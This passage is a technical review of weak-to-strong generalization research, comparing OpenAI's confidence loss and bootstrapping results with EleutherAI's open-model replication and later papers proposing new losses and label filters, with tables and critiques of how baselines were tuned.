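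The confidence loss also helped only when the gap in capability between the models was large. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. This is to be expected, because the loss favors the student's predictions when the models disagree. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If both are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, so favoring the student gains nothing. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 90%, and their mistakes are independent, the student is right in about 86% of disagreements. Burns and colleagues also gave the student's own predictions more weight for the largest students (0.75, against 0.5 for the rest), which may be part of why the benefit grew with student size.

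Some datasets didn't benefit even when the gap was large. Burns and colleagues reported negative results on about two or three of the 22 datasets, and said these tended to behave oddly anyway, with larger models doing worse even on true labels. Setting the threshold so that half of each batch falls above it made little or no difference for most datasets and model pairs, but a significant difference for a few. Some of the gain in those few probably came from knowing that the classes were balanced.

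The confidence loss did not help with reward modelling. Burns and colleagues said this in their announcement and called the method a proof of concept. They list the difference between the text and reward-modelling results as an open question. One possible explanation is that the pretrained student has a clear representation of whether an answer is correct, but not of which reply a person would prefer. Its own predictions would then be a poor guide when it disagrees with the supervisor.

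### What helped on chess and reward modelling

Bootstrapping, in which each model in a chain of increasing size labels data for the next, worked best on chess. As students grew larger relative to their supervisor, accuracy levelled off with naive fine-tuning but kept rising with bootstrapping through two intermediate models, so the largest students gained most. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues found only small improvements from bootstrapping on the text datasets and none on reward modelling.

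This pattern fits the naive results. On chess, small steps recovered much more of the gap than large ones, so it made sense to replace one large step with several small ones. On the other tasks, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap widened, which leaves little reason to take smaller steps. The chess comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the chain had fresh puzzles for each round and trained two extra models. A user with a fixed supply of puzzles would have to divide it between the rounds.

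For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points with generative fine-tuning, which first trains the student on the text of the replies. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the gain is not simply the result of measuring a better starting model against an old ceiling. However, they noted that people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have picked up information that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

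Each of the three settings had a different best method, and no method worked in all of them. Burns and colleagues show the best method for each setting in the chart that introduces their results. Someone facing a new task would have to choose a method without knowing which of the three settings the task resembled.

### The methods that gave little or nothing

Burns and colleagues describe their other attempts in an appendix. The table shows how each compared with naive fine-tuning, unless otherwise noted.

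| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Confidence thresholding | Helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right; no longer useful at around 70% to 80% |
| Entropy or squared confidence term | Helped in early tests with linear probes; generally worse than the confidence loss in fine-tuning |
| Product target | Consistent gains on two text tasks, but well below the confidence loss; a version with the geometric mean gave no gain |
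| Generalised cross-entropy | No improvement |
| Random errors added to the weak labels | Students imitated the supervisor less, especially early in training, but ended up no better |
| Weight decay and dropout | No significant improvement |
| LoRA | No improvement at any rank they tried |
| Linear-probe-then-fine-tune | No improvement |
| Rephrased inputs with a consistency penalty | No improvement on a selection of text datasets |
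| Weight averaging | No improvement |
| Prompting with five weakly labeled examples | Worse for small students; equal or better for the largest, but generally below the confidence loss |

Thresholding is the most informative failure because the weak labels met its main requirement. Burns and colleagues found that these labels were well calibrated, so the confident ones were more accurate. But a separate experiment suggests that keeping mostly easy examples reduces accuracy. Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, then trained models on true labels, using only examples below a chosen difficulty and keeping the number of examples constant. Accuracy generally rose as they admitted harder examples, although large models often did well on easy ones alone.

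A filter that keeps easy examples can therefore lower accuracy even when all the remaining labels are correct. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the benefit of cleaner labels outweighs the harm from favoring easy examples and losing data, but when only 20% or 30% are wrong, it apparently does not. Similarly, models trained only on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

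The entropy and squared terms show that quick tests can mislead. Burns and colleagues often tried ideas first on linear probes, which run much faster than full fine-tuning. They found similar general trends in both settings, and the confidence loss and bootstrapping both first showed promise with probes. The entropy and squared terms, which are simpler confidence terms, also looked useful with probes, but in fine-tuning they generally fell short of the main confidence loss. They gave negative results when one class was much more common than the other, or without the rule that balances the threshold.

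Unlike fine-tuning, prompting doesn't change the student's weights. The student reads a short description of the task and five examples with weak labels, then answers a new question. On seven text datasets, prompting matched or beat naive fine-tuning for the largest students. Burns and colleagues suspected that prompting benefited more than fine-tuning did from similar questions in the pretraining data. Even so, the result suggests that the largest models could do many of these tasks with very little instruction, so part of the gap that the confidence loss recovered may have been easy to recover.

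The rest of the table is limited evidence because Burns and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and say they did not tune each method optimally. Some methods might work with better settings. For example, a poor choice of q in generalised cross-entropy could hide a real benefit. The LoRA result is more convincing because they tried a range of ranks. For most methods they give a verdict without a score, so readers can't tell whether a method had no effect or a benefit too small to notice.

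The same caveat applies to any ranking of the methods. The confidence loss has a gradual warm-up, a threshold rule and a weight that depends on model size, which suggests that it received more development than the others. The product target had a preliminary trial on two tasks. The developed version of the confidence loss beat rough versions of the other methods on text, but the experiments don't show whether it would win after equal tuning. Still, a method that needs careful tuning to beat the baseline is less useful here than elsewhere, since the intended application has no true labels to tune against.

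Other researchers could not repeat the experiments exactly, because the models and the reward-modelling data were private. Burns and colleagues released code that works with open models, but warned that its settings differ from those in the paper. They found that it gave qualitatively similar results when the gap between models was large and they used several random seeds. EleutherAI later tested several modifications on open models, and only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

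### Did students stop copying mistakes?

To find out whether the confidence loss works as intended, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. They calculated it separately for examples the supervisor got right and examples it got wrong. On a yes-or-no task, these two figures and the supervisor's accuracy p determine the student's accuracy:

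student's accuracy = p · (agreement when the supervisor is right) + (1 − p) · (1 − agreement when it is wrong)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student agrees with 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its mistakes. The student's accuracy is 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%, and its agreement with the supervisor is 0.54 + 0.28 = 82%. A student that shared none of the supervisor's mistakes could agree with it on at most 60% of the examples, so agreement above 60% must include shared mistakes.

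With naive fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes. This means the students had learned some of their supervisors' errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though larger models have more capacity to fit their labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. Earlier research on training one model to match another had found similar difficulties.

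The confidence loss significantly lowered student-supervisor agreement on the text datasets, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. If the student in the example copied 30% of the mistakes instead of 70%, its accuracy would rise to 82% and its overall agreement would fall to 66%. In a handful of the most successful cases, Burns and colleagues did see students match the true labels more often than they matched their supervisors.

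These figures are weaker evidence about the mechanism than they may appear. On a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so any method that improves accuracy on the supervisor's mistakes will lower agreement on them. It is more useful to know that most of the fall in agreement came from those mistakes, because a student that had simply become more likely to disagree with the supervisor would have rejected many correct labels too.

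Another experiment suggests that a naive student's activations contain more information about the correct answers than its outputs show. Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit linear probes to the model's final activations. On a subset of the text datasets, a probe on the original pretrained model averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe, the probe's average rose to 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the naive student's own answers. This is not a usable method because the probe needs true labels, but the result indicates that training on flawed labels made the correct distinction easier to read from the student's activations, even while the student was learning to repeat some of the flaws.

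## What did EleutherAI find across 21 datasets?

The research group EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's basic experiment with open models in 2024. Adam Scherlis, Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose published the results as *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used OpenAI's text datasets and tried seven changes to the method. The student beat its supervisor on every dataset that left room for a difference, but none of the changes improved the student consistently.

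### One pair of models, 25 datasets

The supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. Both trained for three passes over their data, with LoRA at rank 8 and batches of 32 examples. The learning rate was 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student.

The training runs were short. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), which reused the model pair and most of the datasets, gives the default sizes in EleutherAI's code. The supervisor and the student each get at most 5,000 training examples, with up to 1,000 more for validation and 5,000 for testing. With those defaults, the student's weights change about 470 times on a large dataset, but fewer than 80 times on QuaRTz, a set of questions about cause and effect that leaves only 833 examples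 for the student. A student that trains so briefly has little opportunity to learn its supervisor's errors, so there may have been less imitation to correct than in a longer run.

EleutherAI stopped the student's training early, based on ROC AUC on a validation set with weak labels. This method doesn't use the true labels, but it only partly protects the student from learning the supervisor's errors. If the student starts to memorize individual wrong labels, it agrees less with the supervisor on new examples, and the rule picks an earlier checkpoint. But learning a systematic error, such as answering no to every long text, increases that agreement because the supervisor makes the same error on new examples, so the rule favors the checkpoint that has learned the error best.

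EleutherAI built its 25 datasets from OpenAI's 22 by using SciQ, a set of science questions, both with and without a supporting passage, and adding two more datasets. Judging by Shin and colleagues' list, the additions were Amazon Polarity, which asks whether a product review is positive, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which consists of chatbot replies that people had compared.

EleutherAI excluded four of the 25 datasets because all three models scored above 0.999 on them, which left no gap to recover. The four were OpenBookQA, which contains science questions, and three ETHICS datasets, which test moral judgement. Near-perfect scores on these tasks are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and the formatting of the examples may have revealed the answers. Of the remaining 21 datasets, two are versions of SciQ that contain the same questions, so they shouldn't count as fully separate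 evidence.

### Gains on every informative dataset

PGR was positive on all 21 datasets. These included HH-RLHF, the dataset most similar to the reward modelling task on which OpenAI's students recovered so little, although a positive PGR can still be small. OpenAI's models shared most of their pretraining data, but EleutherAI's supervisor and student came from different companies, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on a common origin.

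By default, EleutherAI trained its students with cross-entropy plus the confidence loss, at a weight of 0.5. The confidence loss is one of the proposed corrections, so the main result is not strictly a test of naive fine-tuning. Plain cross-entropy appeared only in the comparison of losses, where it did almost as well. Naive fine-tuning would presumably have beaten the supervisor on most of the datasets too, and perhaps on all of them.

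### The seven interventions

The table lists each change, its baseline student, and the result. For the last four changes, the baseline follows from EleutherAI's statement about its default loss.

| Change | Baseline | Result on the 21 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Plain cross-entropy | Better on 16; small and uncertain average gain |
| Entropy version | Plain cross-entropy | Not convincingly better |
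| Confidence window | Plain cross-entropy | Not convincingly better |
| Two rounds of strong-to-strong training | Student with confidence loss | No consistent improvement |
| Probe predictions, with no fine-tuned student | Student with confidence loss | Poor on many datasets, better on a few |
| Dropping the 10% most disputed examples | Student with confidence loss | Worse overall |
| Relabelling with a probe | Student with confidence loss | Worse overall |

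The confidence loss came closest to succeeding, but EleutherAI's significance tests gave only weak evidence that its advantage was real. Two of the same researchers found no advantage in a follow-up, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which studied how best to divide a budget between cheap weak labels and expensive correct ones. They used the same two models and three random seeds, and averaged accuracy over three of the datasets. With at most 170 weak labels and no true ones, the student scored 60% with the ordinary loss and 59% with the confidence loss. With at most 650, the scores were 70% and 69%. These one-point differences mean little because scores vary by two or three points between seeds, but they give no sign of a benefit.

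The follow-up also helps to rule out two technical explanations for the weak result. One is that the confidence loss improved accuracy in a way that would not show up in EleutherAI's metric, ROC AUC, which depends only on how the student ranks the examples. Suppose a student gives every true yes a probability of 0.45 and every true no a probability of 0.2. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it answers no to everything and scores 50% on a balanced test. The confidence loss, whose threshold sits at the median prediction, would push the first group above 0.5 and raise accuracy to 100% without changing the AUC. Mallen and Belrose measured accuracy and found no such gain.

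The other explanation is that EleutherAI had to estimate the threshold from recent predictions, because its code processed one example at a time. Mallen and Belrose processed eight at a time because they considered this setting important for the confidence loss, and the loss still didn't help. But they trained on far fewer weak labels in these comparisons than the sweep's defaults provide, so their result is only a partial check on the sweep.

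EleutherAI may have tested the entropy version at too low a weight. If it used 0.5, as it did for the confidence loss, the penalty was too weak to let the student keep a disagreement with its supervisor, which a weight of 0.75 could have allowed. EleutherAI also tested the confidence window at only one width. Both settings were reasonable, but the results don't show how either loss would perform at others.

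**Strong-to-strong training.** Two rounds of relabelling and retraining did not consistently improve the student, probably because fresh copies of Llama learned the first student's errors too easily.

EleutherAI noted that the method also needs a student that is more accurate than its supervisor on the training data. EleutherAI could check this because it had the true labels, but someone using the method in practice, without those labels, would have to assume it.

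**Probe predictions.** This experiment replaced the fine-tuned student with a probe on the pretrained student's activations. Both kinds of probe, nearest neighbours and logistic regression, did badly on many datasets, with some scores so low that EleutherAI cut them off its chart. A narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling exaggerates such failures, but any negative PGR means that the probe did worse than the labels it learned from. On datasets with a negative PGR, using the supervisor directly would have been better.

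On a few other datasets, a probe beat the fine-tuned student. Nothing in the sweep shows how to predict which datasets those will be, which limits the usefulness of this result.

EleutherAI also used the probes to test its Bayesian account of weak-to-strong generalisation, which implies that a method should do better if it relies more on the student's prior and less on the labels. A nearest-neighbour probe does this by averaging over more neighbours. Accuracy kept rising beyond 50 neighbours on some datasets, but on most it steadily fell. This is evidence against the simplest form of the idea, though not against the whole account. Nearest neighbours treats every difference in the activations as equally important, including differences in topic or style that are irrelevant to the task. Fine-tuning can learn to ignore those differences, so its prior may be much better than the one the probes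 used.

Filtering out a tenth of the data can't help much even when the filter works. Suppose a quarter of the weak labels are wrong. If every dropped example has a wrong label, the error rate falls from 25% to about 17%. If half of them do, it falls to about 22%. If only a quarter do, the filter is no better than chance, so the error rate stays at 25% and the dataset is smaller. Since the probes were often inaccurate, many of the labels that conflicted with their predictions were probably correct. TopoFilter isn't fully comparable with the other filters, because it removed more than a tenth of the data on seven datasets.

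The relabelling result is the least surprising of the seven, given how the probes performed. On any dataset where the probe is worse than the supervisor, relabelling replaces the student's labels with worse ones.

### Why the results differed so much between datasets

EleutherAI remarked on the variation between datasets but did not try to explain it. Shin and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which distinguishes easy patterns, which both the weak model and the student can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The student can learn a hard pattern from an example that contains both kinds, because the weak model can label it reliably using the easy pattern. If an example contains only a hard pattern, its weak label is unreliable and the student can learn little from it. On this account, a dataset's potential for weak-to-strong generalisation depends on how many of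 its examples contain both kinds of pattern.

They estimated that number with the same pair of models. They labeled examples "hard only" if the supervisor had low confidence on them. Among the rest, they labeled examples as containing both patterns if their activations resembled those of the hard-only examples. The share of examples with both patterns ranged from about 13% on PAWS, which tests whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, to 77% on Amazon Polarity. When they trained students on subsets with a controlled share of these examples, accuracy generally rose with the share. In some cases, students trained with too few of them did worse than their supervisors.

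If this is right, a fixed rule such as "drop 10%" is unlikely to suit every dataset, since about half of the PAWS examples were hard only, compared with 8% for Amazon Polarity. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Shin and colleagues tried several measures of resemblance before settling on one, and their students were linear probes, not fine-tuned models. Part of the improvement could also come from cleaner labels, since an example needs a confident weak label to count as containing both patterns.

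### The baseline already had a correction

EleutherAI wrote that the probe methods performed poorly compared with "vanilla" weak-to-strong training. The vanilla student in those experiments was trained with the confidence loss, not by naive fine-tuning. The students trained on filtered data, on relabelled data and in the strong-to-strong rounds also used the confidence loss. Four of the seven experiments therefore compare a method with a student that already had a correction, and three of those four test whether a second correction adds anything to the first.

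That is a harder test than beating naive fine-tuning, because the corrections overlap. The confidence loss already reduces a disputed label's gradient, from 0.5 to 0.15 in the earlier example, so filtering out the label prevents much less harm. A filter that helps on its own could therefore add almost nothing when combined with the confidence loss.

The choice of baseline probably matters little for the probe predictions. The confidence loss changed average scores only slightly, so a probe that lost badly to one kind of student would have lost badly to the other. The baseline matters more for strong-to-strong training, where the results were closer. EleutherAI found that retraining doesn't reliably improve a student trained with the confidence loss, but the sweep did not directly test whether it improves a naive student.

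EleutherAI also reports no repeat runs with different random seeds. With one run per method and dataset, a win or loss on a single dataset could be luck. That includes the probes' occasional successes and the five datasets where the confidence loss didn't help.

### The probes had help from the true labels

To choose settings for its probes, EleutherAI varied the number of neighbours, the logistic regression penalty and the layer that supplied the activations. It then plotted the difference between each probe's ROC AUC and that of the weak labels. Calculating those scores requires the true labels. No combination looked clearly better than the one in the main experiments, which used 50 neighbours, a penalty of 0.01 and the middle layer. The logistic probe did best near that penalty "when it works at all".

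The probes did worse even though EleutherAI had compared their settings using the same measure that determined the final result. This makes the negative result more convincing, because it is hard to blame on carelessly chosen settings. But EleutherAI used one combination of settings for all the datasets, although some would have done better with more neighbours. It also compared settings by the probes' own accuracy, and the probe that predicts best may not be the best at finding bad labels.

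True labels probably also influenced the learning rates. Mallen and Belrose used the same rates for the same two models, and state that they tuned those rates with true labels on Amazon Polarity and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Both datasets are in the sweep. All the fine-tuned students shared one rate, so this probably didn't favor any method by much.

### Had the student anything left to give?

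EleutherAI suggested that the interventions failed because vanilla training "may already be close to eliciting everything" the student knows about these tasks, which would leave little for better methods to add.

The remaining gap to the ceiling seems at first to contradict this. Mallen and Belrose report scores for the same pair of models, averaged over HellaSwag, Social IQa and CosmosQA, which test common sense and reading comprehension. The student scored 75% when trained with the confidence loss on up to 6,500 weak labels, and 86% or 87% when trained on about 4,000 true labels. The gap was roughly eleven points, even though the weakly trained student may have had more labels. Quadrupling the budget raised its score only to 76%, and by then a tenth of the labels were true.

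But the ceiling model may score higher because true labels taught it something new, as well as drawing out knowledge it already had. Only gains from existing knowledge contradict EleutherAI's suggestion. Mallen and Belrose think such gains dominate on these tasks, because training on a few dozen or a few hundred questions improves a model's answers to unrelated ones, and such a small sample can't have taught it those answers. In their results, however, accuracy with true labels alone rose from 80% at about 1,000 labels to 87% at about 4,000. That is slow if the labels only had to indicate the task, so some of the gain may come from new knowledge. The eleven points are therefore an upper estimate of the existing knowledge that the student failed to use.

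A more direct test is to leave the weak labels unchanged and look for a method that produces a more accurate student from them. Mallen and Belrose found one by putting two weakly labeled examples before each question and then fine-tuning the student as usual. With at most 650 weak labels and no true ones, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. The two examples gave the student almost no new information about the task, so ordinary fine-tuning must have left some of the student's knowledge unused. It may leave less unused with the several thousand labels in the EleutherAI sweep, since the benefit of the two examples shrank to about one point when the student had 4,000 true labels.

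On a few of the 21 datasets, a probe given the same weak labels and pretrained model beat the fine-tuned student. Unless those wins were chance, the student's activations held information that fine-tuning had not brought out. Burns and colleagues similarly found that the activations of their GPT-4-family students supported better answers than the students gave.

Harder tasks leave more to recover. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment in which the chat version of the same small Qwen model supervised Qwen3 4B. Two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic had chosen test data on which a student could not succeed by remembering its pretraining text. The EleutherAI sweep did not take this precaution, and its datasets were old and widely available, so Llama's pretraining text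 may have included some of the questions. That would help explain why the student did so well with poor labels and why the corrections added so little.

It seems more likely that the seven tested methods could not elicit what was left than that nothing was left to elicit. All seven used the same weak labels and the same pretrained model, and short training, early stopping and, in most cases, the confidence loss already limited how much the students imitated the weak labels.

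### A small model pair

The most serious limit on the sweep is that it used one pair of models, at sizes where nobody expected the confidence loss to do much. EleutherAI made this point itself by locating its models on OpenAI's scale. It assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, and that developers increase the amount of training text in proportion to a model's size. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of parameters:

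- Llama 3 8B has 1/250 of GPT-4's parameters, so about 1/62,500 of its compute.
- Qwen1.5 0.5B has 1/4,000 of the parameters, so about 1/16,000,000 of the compute.

On this estimate, the supervisor is about as small as the smallest model in OpenAI's study, and the student has 256 times the supervisor's compute. OpenAI's dramatic gains came from pairs that had GPT-4 as the student and a much larger compute gap. The confidence loss also made little difference in OpenAI's results for pairs comparable to EleutherAI's. The sweep is therefore consistent with OpenAI's findings, but it can't confirm or refute the claim about large models.

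The estimate is rough because developers of small open models usually train them on far more text per parameter than this rule assumes. Llama 3 is a clear example. The student therefore probably belongs higher on OpenAI's scale than EleutherAI placed it. A better-trained student is also more likely to be right when it disagrees with its supervisor, and the confidence loss depends on this.

Because the same method can help on one task or model size and fail on another, EleutherAI concluded that people who supervise a more capable system need a way to check how it has generalised, using a signal more reliable than the labels it was trained on. Without the true labels, EleutherAI could not have identified the 16 datasets on which the confidence loss helped.

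## Do papers that propose new methods report larger gains?

Papers that propose new methods report more consistent gains than the sweeps. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 give full tables, with 49 comparisons between a new method and naive fine-tuning. The new method beat naive fine-tuning in 47 of them, and each paper's average gain was between 0.8 and 3.7 points of accuracy. EleutherAI found no consistent improvement from any of its seven changes. Older methods also did worse than the new ones in the same tables. For example, the confidence loss beat naive fine-tuning in only a little over half of its comparisons.

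### The new methods and their tests

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, proposes training the student on its own answers where they are probably right. The method first uses true labels from ARC, a set of school science questions, to train a classifier that predicts whether the student can answer a question correctly. Where the classifier gives a probability above 0.8, the student's answer replaces the weak label. The method then shifts the remaining weak labels slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

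*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters the weak labels. A small network takes the supervisor's activations at the end of its answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The network is trained on a dataset with true labels and then scores weak labels on other data. The student trains only on the highest-scoring examples.

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They represent each category by one vector, initially CLIP's encoding of a short phrase containing the category's name. The student assigns an image to the category with the most similar vector, and training on the weak labels adjusts only these vectors.

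The other two papers, which share three authors, change the loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reverse KL divergence, so that the student concentrates on answers its supervisor is confident about. Xu and colleagues propose the mixed loss, which applies reverse cross-entropy only to the least confident weak labels.

The table gives average accuracy for the four papers that include full tables. "Best older" is the established correction with the highest average among those tested in every comparison. The averages cover very different tasks, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

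| Source | Supervisor and student | Comparisons | Runs | Naive | Best older | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-2 or Qwen 1.8B; Qwen 14B | 6, on three text datasets | Not stated | 77.7 | 78.8 (reverse KL) | 80.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs from the GPT-2 and Qwen families; AlexNet and DINO | 17, on three text datasets and ImageNet | At least 3 | 81.9 | 82.6 (symmetric cross-entropy) | 82.7 |
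| Li and colleagues | Small image classifiers; CLIP | 6, on the domains of DomainNet | 5 | 61.1 | 60.9 (adaptive confidence loss) | 64.7 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models; students up to 14B | 20, on general knowledge, mathematics and chess | One figure per comparison | 45.8 | 46.9 (confidence filter) | 48.8 |

Yao and colleagues present their results in charts. They used two datasets of chatbot replies, with three runs and 12 comparisons for each of two model families. Reverse KL beat ordinary forward KL in all 12 GPT-2 comparisons, but the reverse losses won only 7 of the 12 Pythia comparisons. They attribute the difference to Pythia supervisors giving cleaner labels, which leave less for a reverse loss to correct. They argue that forward KL makes a student copy its supervisor's unreliable probabilities for the various wrong answers, but this argument is weak for their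 own experiments, where each question has only one wrong answer.

### How often each method beats naive fine-tuning

The next table counts wins over naive fine-tuning and gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source | Method | Wins | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Confidence loss | 4 of 6 | +0.8 | −3.7 to +4.3 |
| | Product target | 5 of 6 | +0.8 | −4.9 to +3.7 |
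| | Adaptive confidence loss | 2 of 6 | −1.7 | −4.2 to +1.5 |
| | Reverse KL | 6 of 6 | +1.1 | +0.4 to +2.1 |
| | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 4 of 6 | +0.9 | −0.1 to +2.5 |
| | **New method** | 6 of 6 | +3.1 | +2.5 to +5.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Confidence loss | 11 of 17 | +0.3 | −0.4 to +1.7 |
| | Reverse cross-entropy | 9 of 17, one tie | −1.5 | −17.0 to +1.4 |
| | Symmetric cross-entropy | 15 of 17 | +0.7 | −0.4 to +3.0 |
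| | **New method** | 16 of 17, one tie | +0.8 | 0 to +3.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Confidence loss | 1 of 6 | −7.1 | −17.6 to +0.3 |
| | Adaptive confidence loss | 2 of 6 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +0.3 |
| | **New method** | 5 of 6 | +3.7 | −0.2 to +10.4 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Confidence filter | 14 of 20, one tie | +1.2 | −0.6 to +9.9 |
| | Agreement of two supervisors | 5 of 8 | +0.2 | −1.3 to +2.0 |
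| | **New method** | 20 of 20 | +3.0 | +0.6 to +8.4 |

Among the older methods, the adaptive confidence loss varies the weight of the student's own prediction from example to example. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Symmetric cross-entropy, which comes from 2019 work on wrong labels, is a weighted sum of the ordinary and reverse cross-entropies.

The rows for Li and colleagues depend on which of their baselines counts as naive fine-tuning. Their cross-entropy baseline uses only the supervisor's top answer. Their distillation baseline uses the supervisor's full probabilities, as OpenAI and EleutherAI did, so the table uses that one, with a linear classifier on top of CLIP. The confidence loss beats the cross-entropy baseline in four of six comparisons, but beats distillation in only one. The headline gains for Li and colleagues' new method are measured against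 the best of eight baselines in each domain, and range from −0.19 to 10.11 points. The largest gain came on Infograph, where the supervisor was right only 32% of the time. Without that domain, the average margin over the best baseline falls from about 3.5 points to 2.1.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the new method also beat the best of five older losses in every comparison, by 0.06 to 2.35 points. Each of the five was the best older loss at least once, so these results would have been little help in choosing one for a new task.

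Symmetric cross-entropy, an older method for handling noisy labels in general, had nearly the same average gain as the new loss from Xu and colleagues, and it beat that loss in five of the six comparisons on the chatbot-reply dataset HH-RLHF. Most of the new loss's gain was therefore already available from an existing method, which neither OpenAI nor EleutherAI had tested.

Reverse cross-entropy on its own was much less reliable. It lost 17 and 12 points on ImageNet. It pushes the student towards full confidence in the supervisor's first choice, and AlexNet's first choice is often wrong. Concentrating on the supervisor's most confident answer was supposed to help on tasks with many possible wrong answers, such as ImageNet with its 1,000 categories.

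### The confidence loss as somebody else's baseline

No one who used the confidence loss as a baseline reproduced the gains that OpenAI reported with GPT-4. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and Xu and colleagues, who proposed rival methods, together report 21 comparisons on text. The confidence loss won 14 of them, with an average gain of about half a point. EleutherAI, a neutral party, found a similar result, with wins on 16 of 21 datasets and a small, uncertain average gain.

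A larger gap between supervisor and student didn't produce a larger average benefit either. When Qwen 14B was the student, the confidence loss improved results by an average of 0.7 points with GPT-2 as the supervisor and 1.0 points with the stronger Qwen 1.8B. The results with GPT-2 varied much more, with a gain of 4.3 points on SciQ and a drop of 3.7 on BoolQ.

The naive student's accuracy helps explain this contrast, because the confidence loss helps only if the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor. On SciQ, the naive student was 13 points more accurate than its GPT-2 supervisor, so it was right in a clear majority of them. On BoolQ it was only one point more accurate, so the disagreements split almost evenly and the student's predictions were a poor guide. The explanation works less well with Qwen 1.8B as the supervisor. The naive student beat it by about two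 points on both BoolQ and CosmosQA, but the confidence loss helped only on BoolQ.

The image results are worse in two domains, Infograph and Quickdraw, where the confidence loss with a linear classifier scored 17 to 18 points below distillation and well below the supervisor. These are the only two domains where the supervisor was right less than half the time. On a different image dataset, OfficeHome, Li and colleagues found that the confidence loss beat distillation in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

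Two papers seem to disagree about how much weight the loss should have. Yao and colleagues added it at a weight of 0.2 and found a slight improvement, in a test limited to GPT-2 models and one dataset. They chose a low weight because they worried that the loss would be unstable in their small batches of 16 examples. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, varied the maximum weight from 0 to 1 and found that performance tended to worsen as the weight rose. They settled on values between 0.1 and 0.3. Their main question was whether students inherit fairness and robustness from their supervisors, so they had no rival loss to promote. Most of their experiments used Pythia models, with a supervisor of 14 million parameters and a student of 410 million.

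The two findings are compatible, because at a low weight the confidence loss does little. Suppose the student answers yes and the weak label w is below one half. The student can keep its answer only if the mixed target stays above one half:

(1 − a) · w + a > 0.5, which means w > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a)

At a = 0.5, this holds for any weak label above 0. At a = 0.2, it holds only for weak labels above 0.375, so the student's prediction can override a weak label that disagrees with it only when that label is close to 0.5. A weight of 0.2 is therefore a mild correction, and we would expect a small benefit. A higher weight preserves more of the student's disagreements with the weak labels, which helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees, and a student with 410 million parameters may not be. OpenAI also found that the loss slightly hurt its smaller students.

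### Who tuned the baselines?

Of the five groups that propose a method, only Xu and colleagues clearly describe tuning older methods separately. They tried four settings for their own loss, five for symmetric cross-entropy and six for the confidence loss, and reported the best result for each in their main table. They list no such search for naive fine-tuning. This favors all three corrections over the baseline, since the best of several runs tends to beat a single run even if the settings make no difference. But it makes the confidence loss's record look weaker, because that loss won only 7 of the 12 main-table comparisons even though it was tried with the most settings.

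Xu and colleagues may also have implemented the confidence loss incorrectly. In the original loss, the weight on the student's own predictions rises from 0 during the warm-up. In their formula, the weight on the weak labels rises from 0 instead, so the student would start by training entirely on its own predictions. This may be only a notation error, but if the code matches the formula, the baseline had a serious handicap.

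The other papers say less:

- *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the default settings of OpenAI's public code. It fixes four additional constants for the new method in all experiments, without explaining how the inventors chose them, and doesn't mention tuning the older losses.
- Yao and colleagues used one learning rate and one pass over the data for every loss. Reverse KL has no settings of its own, so extra tuning is an unlikely explanation for its wins. The shared learning rate could still suit one loss better than another.
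- Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the weakly labeled images for tuning, which avoids the use of true labels. They don't say whether each baseline had its own search.
- Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared selection rules under a fixed training recipe for each domain. They chose which activations the filter reads in separate experiments on chess.

None of these papers describes an effort like Anthropic's seven days of refining older methods. The question of how much the baselines were refined also applies to other method papers, such as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which proposes RAVEN and compares it with the confidence loss and bootstrapping.

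### Extra information for the new method

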